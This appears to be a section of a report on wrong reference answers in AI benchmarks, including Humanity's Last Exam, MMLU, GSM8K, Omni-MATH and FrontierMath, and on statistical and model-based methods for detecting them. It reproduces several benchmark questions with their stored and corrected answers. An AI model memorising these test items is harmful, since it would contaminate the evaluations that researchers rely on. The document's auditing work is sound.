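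The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

### What do snakeflies eat?

Another disputed question is about snakeflies, a small order of predatory insects. It asks which foods observers have recorded the adults eating. The first five options are single foods: nectar (A), pollen from the māhoe tree (B), fungus (C), leaves of the karamū shrub (D) and aphids from the totara tree (E). The other two combine the aphids with nectar (F) or with karamū leaves (G).

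The stored answer is A. According to the author's rationale, the names in B, D and E refer to species found only in New Zealand, where nobody has ever found a snakefly. That rules out B, D and E, and with them F and G, leaving only nectar and fungus. The author adds that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar. (People did introduce snakeflies to New Zealand around the start of the twentieth century, but the insects did not become established.)

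FutureHouse could not find those papers. It found reports of nectar-feeding in related insects, but none for snakeflies. In one study, researchers found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of insects from the wider group that includes snakeflies. A solver who knows that snakeflies hunt aphids may well choose E and miss the point about New Zealand.

Whether the reference is wrong depends on what the question requires. If it asks for the most plausible option, A is a reasonable answer by elimination, but if it asks for a recorded observation, the answer needs a source, and FutureHouse found none.

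### The organisers' reply: 18% or 29%

In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the public exam. The figure was about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions chosen in response to the audit. They argued that this level of disagreement is in line with other difficult benchmarks, and that even expert physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

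They also objected to searching the literature for proof of each answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the best available option, as the snakefly question arguably does. Other answers come from a contributor's own research experience and may not appear in any paper. That is a fair defence of the contributor, but it means no one else can check the answer.

Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how each side combined its reviewers' opinions. The organisers had several experts review a question and did not count it as disputed if only one objected. If one objection had been enough, the rate on the health-focused subset would have risen from 18% to 25%. The organisers considered this stricter rule close to FutureHouse's. The remaining four points are within the audit's sampling error.

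Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another. Then 14% of sound questions will receive at least one objection, but fewer than 1% will receive two or more. Requiring a second objection therefore removes most false alarms. It also misses some real errors, because in a specialised field only one of the three may know enough to see the mistake.

The two sides also counted different things. If one paper supports the stored answer and another contradicts it, FutureHouse's test counts a conflict, while a panel of experts may still agree that the stored answer is more plausible. A solver that gives the other published answer then loses the mark without having made a clear mistake. Such a question is better described as ill-posed than as having a wrong reference, but the effect on the score is the same. A published paper can also be wrong and the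 exam's author right. Neither 18% nor 29% therefore directly measures the reference error rate. Both figures describe the exam as the organisers released it, before any systematic correction.

### HLE-Verified: 2,500 questions checked again

The organisers announced a continuously updated version, HLE-Rolling. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, independently reviewed the whole exam. They had experts judge each problem, answer and rationale separately. They also had several models attempt each question up to eight times. They treated disagreement between the models' answers and the reference as a warning sign and left the decision to experts.

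When a question looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose or combined them. A correction could not change what the question was meant to test. The result was:

- 668 questions verified without changes
- 1,143 questions revised and verified
- 689 questions left as uncertain

More than 668 of the original questions were usable. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the rationale, which does not affect the score, and others had badly formatted formulas. The reviewers could neither confirm nor refute the questions in the uncertain group, often because they lacked the specialised knowledge.

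Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. In the table, "revised questions" are those whose problem or answer changed. They make up about 26% of the full set, judging by the gain on them compared with the gain on the full set, and the last column is an estimate based on that share.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions (estimate) |
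|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

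The corrections raised the scores by 8 to 12 points, so 11% to 15% of each model's recorded failures were due to errors in the benchmark. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models separated, but some gaps narrowed. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

These results also support the assumption behind the filter formula. On the revised questions, the models matched the original reference only 8% to 20% of the time. Some of those matches must have been on questions whose answer never changed, so the models repeated wrong references even less often.

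The last two columns show the pattern we would expect from the filter. Grok answered 43% of the revised questions correctly but only about 24% of the others. A question with a wrong reference answer can pass the filter without being difficult, so once someone corrects the answer, the question is easier than those that passed because models couldn't answer them. The repair process could also have produced some of this difference, because experts can settle easier questions more readily, and the models that proposed corrections may have moved the new answers towards those that models tend to give.

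Wrong references had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. The exam measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In its early results, Scale AI found accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, and took this as strong evidence that models were making up answers. But when the reference is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident error. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 on the full set, so the model was still overconfident, but less than it had appeared.

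### Corrections that remain open to dispute

One of the revised computer science questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to make a language model produce text faster. A quick draft model proposes the next token, and the main model, called the target, accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to that token. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original reference was "less than 1", because the graphics processor uses different routines for the two roles and rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since identical probabilities have a ratio of 1.

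That is correct for the algorithm. But the question describes a practical test of a working system, and an engineer who ran it might well see a rate just below 1. The original author may have written a poor question and given a defensible answer to it. If so, adding a clarifying sentence to the question would have been a better fix than replacing the answer.

Physics is even less settled. Reviewers marked the problem statements as uncertain in about two thirds of the physics questions that did not pass the first stage of *HLE-Verified*. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well models check reasoning, researchers closely reviewed 99 of the exam's text-only physics questions, all with exact answers that take several steps to reach. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them, which suggests an error rate between 10% and 25% for questions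 of this kind. The researchers later dropped another 11 questions, some because they were ill-posed. Three described an imaginary universe with different laws of physics, but too loosely to give a unique answer. The researchers reported the 16 errors to the organisers in 2026, more than a year after the bug bounty began.

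## MMLU, GSM8K and Omni-MATH: finding wrong answers from many models' responses

For *HLE-Verified*, experts rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but few maintainers can afford that. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has over 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Dozens of models have already answered them, and leaderboards often keep every result, so researchers can search the results for questions with an odd pattern of successes and failures and have people check only those.

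### The pattern that a wrong reference leaves

The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each problem. An entry is 1 if the model's response matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a real table of this kind, with 71 models and 13,868 questions, or nearly a million entries. This invented one has six of each:

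| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Score on problems 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the six models matched the reference on problem 5 and two on problem 6, so the problems look equally hard by that measure. But the models that solved problem 5 also do well elsewhere, while only the two weakest models matched the reference on problem 6. This pattern could arise if problem 6 were a multiple-choice version of the earlier train problem, with 55 stored as the answer instead of 60. Models A to D would lose the mark for choosing the right speed, and E and F would gain it by making the same mistake as the author.

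A correlation turns this impression into a number. Let x be a model's score on the other five problems and y its result on the problem in question. For problem 6, the average of x is 3 and the average of y is 1/3, which gives

Σ(x − 3)(y − 1/3) = −4

Σ(x − 3)² = 14

Σ(y − 1/3)² = 4/3

r = −4 / √(14 × 4/3) = −0.93

The same calculation for problem 5 gives +0.43. Better models should do better on a sound problem, so its correlation should be positive.

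Six models are too few for a real audit. If two of the six matched a reference answer by luck, they would be the two weakest models one time in 15. In a benchmark with thousands of problems, that would produce many false alarms.

The ones and zeros also don't show which answer each model gave. If A, B, C and D all chose 60 on problem 6, the reference answer is suspect, but if they chose different wrong options, the problem may just be hard.

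### Twelve models against the MMLU key

In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the reference answer.

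The reference answer was wrong in all 63 settled disputes, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct. In the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the reference answer. MMLU-Redux, a manual audit described in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already identified 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance identified the other 29.

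Even if the reference is right in all six unsettled cases, 91% of the flags were correct. In FLAME, only 2 of the 88 disputed references were wrong. Agreement among 12 models is much stronger evidence of an error than a single model's disagreement with the reference, although FLAME probably also had fewer errors to find.

One of the faulty questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The reference answer is that both fall. But GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If the system costs $1,000, consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP doesn't change. All 12 models chose the answer that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

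Requiring unanimity misses many errors, however. MMLU-Redux had corrected the references for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original reference on only 34 of these. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

One reason is that a single dissenting model can hide an error. Suppose each model independently gives the right answer to 93% of the questions with wrong references. All 12 will then be right on only 42% of those questions, but at least ten will be right on 95%. Requiring only ten of the 12 models to agree should therefore catch more errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

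Memorisation may hide other wrong reference answers, because a model that has memorised one will agree with it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that models sometimes gave the stored answer even when it was wrong, and suggests that they had learned MMLU's questions during training.

If the method catches 40% of all wrong references, the 63 it found imply about 158 in the whole set, or 2.9%. This estimate is rough, because the 85 known errors may be easier or harder to catch than the rest. MMLU-Redux put the share of faulty questions in MMLU at 6.5%, but that figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong references. In virology, over 57% of the questions examined had errors, with a wrong reference in 30% and unclear wording in 15%.

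### When the models agree on a mistake

Every model failing a question is much weaker evidence of a faulty reference answer than nearly every model choosing the same other option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the responses of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions, but the reference answer was correct for most of these. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which differed from the reference answer. For six of the seven, either the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

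A few models can easily agree because they share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to check MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all usable answers agreed with each other but not with the reference. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. The paper therefore calls the 134 questions candidates and leaves people to judge whether the reference answers are wrong.

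Unanimous answers are also less reliable on difficult subjects. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks, and 79% of the time on a fourth, written at expert level.

The researchers also retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the models again. The majority abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without giving them any evidence, changed none of the 746 answers. A maintainer could use retrieved evidence to decide which flags to review first, but it can't replace the review because the majority kept most of the wrong answers.

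Disagreement among strong models often has a different cause. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the references of 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer then tried to defend each reference that it had criticised. Four leading models had disagreed on 445 of the questions, and 60 flags on these survived the second review:

- 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed
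- 15 had another answer that was equally defensible
- 4 had a wrong reference
- 2 had an outdated reference

The questions that all 12 tested models had missed were more suspicious. At least eight models agreed on another answer to 94 of these questions, and 59 of the 94 stayed flagged. Removing every flagged question raised each model's accuracy by two or three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied. Clinicians have not yet checked the flags, so some may reflect mistakes that the auditing model shares with the models it was judging.

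### Fantastic Bugs: problems that correlate the wrong way

Yue and Vance's method needs the models' actual answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* can flag a problem using only whether each model's answer was marked right or wrong. Stanford AI Lab describes the three statistics used. One is the correlation between models' results on a problem and their total scores, which is close to the calculation above. The other two compare problems in pairs. One of these, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that each pass or fail reflects an underlying continuous quantity and estimates how closely the quantities for two problems are related.

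The third, the scalability coefficient, is based on reversals. A reversal occurs when a model matches the reference on the harder of two problems but not on the easier one. In its standard form, the coefficient is

H = 1 − (observed reversals) / (reversals expected by chance)

In the invented table, three models solved problem 3 and two matched the reference on each of problems 5 and 6. If the results were unrelated, we would expect 6 × (2/6) × (3/6) = 1 reversal between problem 3 and each of the other two. Both models that solved problem 5 also solved problem 3, so there are no reversals and H = 1. Neither model that matched the reference on problem 6 solved problem 3, so there are two reversals and H = −1.

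A negative value is suspicious for a mathematical reason. Let p₁(θ) and p₂(θ) be the chances that a model with ability θ matches the references of two problems. If ability is the only thing that links the two results X₁ and X₂, their covariance is

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(p₁(θ), p₂(θ))

If a model's chance of answering each of two problems correctly rises with its ability, the two chances cannot have a negative covariance across models. A negative covariance therefore means either that better models do worse on at least one of the problems or that a single ability doesn't describe the models well. For example, a model trained mainly on law and another trained mainly on mathematics could produce negative values on sound problems.

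The researchers first tested the statistics on 997 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. People had marked 88 of them as invalid. Each statistic ranked many of the invalid problems near the top of its list and few further down. The statistics also flagged different problems, so no single one was enough.

They then applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 42 of the 50 flags (84%) were correct. Reviewing flagged questions can take special knowledge. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exam questions, a native speaker found reasoning questions whose answers depended on cultural norms. A foreign reviewer with a translation tool could easily miss that.

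Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second place. Wrong references probably weren't the main reason, because when people inspected the first 100 problems, they found about 30 invalid ones, of which about 28 had grading faults, one had a wrong reference and one was ambiguous. As on PHYBench, a grader that rejects one model's way of writing answers can push that model far down the table.

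Guo audited ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, and corrected labels across the whole set, mostly using model judges. Guo reports that the corrections raised the best model's accuracy from 42.2% to 55.5%, but no model in the top ten moved more than one place in the rankings.

### Testing whether better models do worse

Land and Bikel's audit uses a more elaborate statistical model. They collected the results of 114 AI models on 20,986 problems from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to pick the best of several responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K.

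Land and Bikel assume that a model with ability θ matches a problem's reference with probability

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

b is the problem's difficulty, as in the Rasch model that MathDuels uses. The steepness a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The chance approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound multiple-choice problem with four options, c is often near one quarter, because weak models guess, and d is near 1. If the reference is wrong, d should be close to zero.

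Estimating d directly works poorly, because the fitting procedure can settle on a misleading value and most estimates end up at 0 or 1, which leaves no way to rank the worst problems. Land and Bikel instead fit each problem twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare how well the curves explain the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the curve assigns to each model's actual result. A positive Δℓ means the results fit better if stronger models are less likely to match the reference.

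For problem 6 in the invented table, a curve with d = 1 can't fall as ability rises, so the best it can do is stay nearly flat at one third. Its average is

ℓ = (2 ln(1/3) + 4 ln(2/3)) / 6 = −0.64

A curve with d = 0 can fit all six results almost perfectly by dropping steeply between models E and D, so its ℓ is close to 0. The difference is about 0.64, which flags the problem. For problem 5, Δℓ is negative.

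In the real data, 874 problems had a positive Δℓ. To estimate how many were faulty, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments for and against each reference answer and classify it as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the top 200 flags, excluding subjective cases, 95% of the reference answers were wrong. Across all 874, 81% were wrong or subjective.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which had read other strong models' arguments and so may share the mistakes that caused a problem to be flagged. Removing GPT-5.4 from the table of results hardly changed the ranking of suspicious problems, but this doesn't rule out mistakes common to the other models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the highest-ranked problems by hand, except those from GPQA. They confirmed many errors and found that GPT-5.4 had sometimes endorsed a reference answer when the choice was a matter of taste.

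A much simpler rule did nearly as well. Ranking problems by how many of the ten strongest models missed the reference gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The advantage of the more elaborate method also depends on having many models:

| Models in the table | Precision in the top 100 flags |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

With only seven models, simply counting how many disagreed with the reference was slightly better, at 75%.

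Some problems with correct reference answers produce the same pattern as those with wrong ones. Weak models may choose at random and sometimes be right, while stronger models have learned just enough to choose a plausible wrong option. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA problems, and Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms because two independent experts had answered each one correctly. They recommend using Δℓ to choose problems for review, not to change references automatically.

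The method also can't rank a problem on which every model fails, because identical scores can't show whether better models do worse on it. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 such problems separately and judged 22 references wrong and five subjective. A rule based on unanimity would catch such cases, so it is worth running alongside the statistical methods. Neither approach can detect a wrong reference that every model matches.

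### One mistake, three benchmarks

Tracing flagged problems to their origins can reveal errors in other benchmarks. One GSM8K problem says that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240, but the reference is 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they used the reference as the correct option and models' mistakes as the wrong ones. The new version's options don't include 240, so no solver can give the correct answer.

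Another error passed through three datasets. A hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The problem asks for the length of its path. The prey lands at x = 90, so the length is

L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx = (45/4)(4√17 + ln(4 + √17)) ≈ 209.1 metres

The original dataset, SciBench, gives the answer as 209.1. In MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice version of the problem, 209.1 is option F, but the answer key lists option B, 198.7. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can recognise the better of two responses, uses the same key. Its two responses to this problem give 198.7 and 202.7. Both are wrong, but a model is marked correct only if it prefers the first.

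Correcting MMLU-Pro alone would not fix the copy in JudgeBench, so a maintainer who finds an error also needs to find out where the question came from and who has reused it.

### Omni-MATH: why a flag needs a cause

A zero in the table may come from a fault in the grader, the problem or the reference answer, and the statistics don't show which. Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems, has all three kinds of fault. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe a revision, Omni-MATH-2, in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. A mathematician read every problem twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example to repair formulas or restore missing information.

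They also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Some have more than one tag:

- 115 ask for a proof, although the stored answer may be no more than "Yes, proven"
- 61 come with an image, which is often missing
- 54 ask for an estimate, which the original contest scored by how close it was
- 25 are empty, duplicated or otherwise unusable

One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but has no figure. OpenAI's GPT-5 responded with a request for the diagram and was marked wrong because the reference answer is 23. GPT-5 reported missing information on 28 of the 61 image problems, and the researchers confirmed that it was missing. One grader marked all 28 responses wrong, and another marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the contest but got no credit.

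The reference answer of 23 is the correct perimeter for the shape in the figure, so the fix is to add the missing figure without changing the answer.

### A wrong grade or a wrong reference?

Ballon and colleagues then tested five models on the remaining 4,181 problems. They graded the answers with both Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's creators had trained to grade answers, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general model. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

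The two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. They attributed 14 to faults in the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete references and three ill-posed problems. Excluding these, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it treated equal expressions as different.

Some of these equalities are hard to see. One reference is the sum

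min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The mathematicians proved, with help from several models, that the two agree for every n. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it contained a rounding function that the reference did not.

In another case, the better grader gave the worse verdict. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 instead gave every pair that satisfies

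m² + n² = 5(mn − 1)

The pair (9, 2) is a solution, since 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17, but the reference leaves it out. There are infinitely many solutions. For a fixed n, the equation is quadratic in m and its two roots add up to 5n, so each pair leads to another. Starting from (2, 9), we get (5 × 9 − 2, 9) = (43, 9), and so on. GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for bad reasons.

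If the sample is typical, about 37 of the 338 disagreements involve a wrong or incomplete reference. There may be more among the answers on which the graders agreed. Two graders that both follow a wrong reference will both reject a correct response, so comparing graders mainly exposes grading errors. To find wrong references, a reviewer needs to compare the solvers' answers with one another:

| What the strong models' responses have in common | Likely cause | What to do |
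|---|---|---|
| They equal the reference but have a different form | Grader | Mark them again |
| They agree on an answer that differs from the reference | Wrong reference, or a shared mistake | Solve the problem independently |
| They divide between two well-argued answers | Ambiguous problem, or several valid answers | Clarify it or accept both |
| They point out that something is missing | Missing figure or condition | Restore it or remove the problem |
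| They give many different answers | Probably just a hard problem | Check it if time allows |

Even cases in the first row can require judgment. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers to an exact calculation but may both be acceptable in an applied problem. It attributes such disputes to unstated assumptions about which answers count as equivalent, so someone must decide what the problem requires before marking again can settle them.

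How often a grader makes mistakes depends mostly on its method and the form of the answers. *AutoVerifier* found that, across four collections of responses used to test graders, exact text matching gave the right verdict 57% of the time on average, compared with 91% for a small GPT-5.4 model. Simple numerical answers are much easier to grade. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a study based on Korean university entrance exams, GPT-5 agreed with exact rules on 99.3% of about 70,000 responses with whole-number answers.

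Good recent graders also tend to agree with one another. When researchers re-marked answers for *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) with three recent models, no solver's score changed by more than 1.6 points. But a seemingly minor grading rule can affect scores much more than the choice of grading model. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) changed only what a grading program does when it can't find an answer in a response, and accuracy on the same responses moved by up to 22 points.

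Regrading the stored responses with a second grader is therefore a sensible step before experts review the flags. It requires no new answers from the solvers and removes many of the flags that weren't caused by a wrong reference answer.

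## FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval: models find errors in experts' answers

Searching many models' results for suspicious answers works only if someone can settle the disputes. For research-level problems, few people can, and the best qualified is often the problem's author. Models are now strong enough to find errors in these authors' answers, which has led to corrections in FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and in TheoPhysEval, a smaller set in theoretical physics.

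### How experts wrote and checked FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote the 350 problems of the original FrontierMath, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 as research level. A specialist typically needs several hours for a problem and may need several days for the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All but 12 of the problems are private.

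A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the result, often a whole number or an exact expression. A program runs the function and checks only the result, not the reasoning. On two Tier 4 problems, models found the right answers by numerical shortcuts that the author had not intended, and still got credit.

Another mathematician reviewed each problem blind. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that this reviewer checked whether the problem was correct, clear and original, whether it had a single answer, and whether the marking program worked. Other reviewers later re-examined a sample of 35 problems and found two wrong reference answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems whose answers were too easy to guess.

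Epoch AI reported that about one problem in 20 needed correction in its second reviews, a rate it compared with ImageNet's. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the error rate estimated at the original release as 7%, which covers fatal ambiguities, wrong reference answers and faulty marking programs. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

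### From two repairs to 147

The first signs of a larger problem came in January 2026. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a different repair for each of the two faults. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, which gave five OpenAI entries one more correct answer each. The other was in the problem statement, and regrading couldn't fix it because the models had answered a different question. Epoch AI corrected the statement and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved it. The tier has 48 private problems, so each repair added 2.1 percentage points to the score of any model that benefited.

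Epoch AI also corrected the statement of a public problem. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as printed, but the author had intended a different problem. They were unlikely to reach the same 12-digit number by chance, so their agreement was good evidence that they had all solved the printed problem.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June:

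| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the faults "small but critical errors". The newsletter, the May notice and the changelog do not explain which models flagged the problems, how people confirmed the flags, or how the faults were divided among problem statements, reference answers and marking programs. The 42% is therefore the share of problems with any of these faults, and the share with wrong reference answers could be much lower.

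The final count is also about 30 problems higher than a third of 350. The review may have flagged more problems after May, or the human reviewers may have found faults that the models missed.

It is plausible that most of the flags were right, because errors were so common. In the earlier example, where 5% of the items were faulty, only 30% of the verifier's flags were right. If 42% of the items were faulty, 85% of the same verifier's flags would be right.

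### Why the earlier reviews missed so much

If 42% of the problems were already faulty when the second reviewers drew their sample of 35, about 15 of those should have been faulty. The reviewers found two wrong references and six missing assumptions. If these were eight different problems, they make up 23% of the sample, which is much closer to 42% than the early estimates of 5% and 7% are. Those estimates seem to have left out most of the missing assumptions, perhaps because the reviewers thought solvers would supply them. Finding eight faulty problems in a sample of 35 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 40%.

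Specialists easily overlook a missing assumption because they fill in their field's usual convention without noticing. The problem's author does the same, so the author and the reviewer can agree on an answer that doesn't follow from the problem as written.

Wrong answers are hard to catch because the surest check is to solve the problem independently, which can take days, and the reviewers had several other things to assess. Following the author's solution to see whether each step is plausible is a much weaker check, and it can miss the sort of small slip that Epoch AI describes.

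A second human review cannot count the faults that both reviews tend to miss. The fault rate it finds is the true rate multiplied by the share of faults the reviewers catch. If the true rate was 42% and the reviewers found faults in 5% of problems, they caught about one fault in eight. Epoch AI could not have known this in advance without testing the reviewers on problems whose faults it already knew.

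### A forecast built on faulty problems

The errors had already affected what Epoch AI concluded from the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The models had solved 165 of them, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI estimated that they would solve at most 70% even with unlimited runs. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty and concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

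Version 2 makes that conclusion doubtful. Between 118 and 128 of those 290 problems needed correction or removal, depending on how many of the ten public problems were among the 123 corrected ones. The models had left 125 of the 290 unsolved. If a model could never get credit for a faulty problem, nearly all of the unsolved problems were faulty.

The real overlap was probably smaller. A model can guess a missing assumption and match the reference, so it may have solved some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected. But many of the faulty problems must have been among the unsolved ones, for the same reason that difficulty filters select problems with wrong references. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Some of those ten may have been impossible to answer as Epoch AI had stored them.

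### How much the corrections could raise a score

Epoch AI reports that all the models scored higher on version 2 and ranked in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter doesn't give any model's scores on both versions, but the counts of corrected and removed problems limit how far a score could rise.

GPT-5.4 Pro is a useful example because its results on the old version are available in detail. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives it 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. The second score is 18 of the 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private problems in Tier 4, so all seven removals came from the private set. Three assumptions make the calculation possible:

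- The 12 corrected problems were all private too.
- GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 faulty problems.
- It would give the same answers again to the 29 problems that Epoch AI left alone.

Removing the seven problems would raise the model's score from 18/48 (38%) to 18/41 (44%). The model had solved 18 of the 29 unchanged problems, or 62%. If it solved the 12 corrected problems at the same rate, it would gain about seven more and score about 62% on version 2. If it solved all 12, it would score 30/41 (73%), nearly double its original score, but about 62% is more likely.

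The same method can test any reported rise. For instance, a jump from 35% to 73% on Tier 4 would mean going from 17 right answers out of 48 to 30 out of 41, a gain of 13. The corrections could account for at most 12 of these. If the model did as well on the corrected problems as on the unchanged ones (17 of 29), the corrections would account for about seven, and the other six or so would need another explanation.

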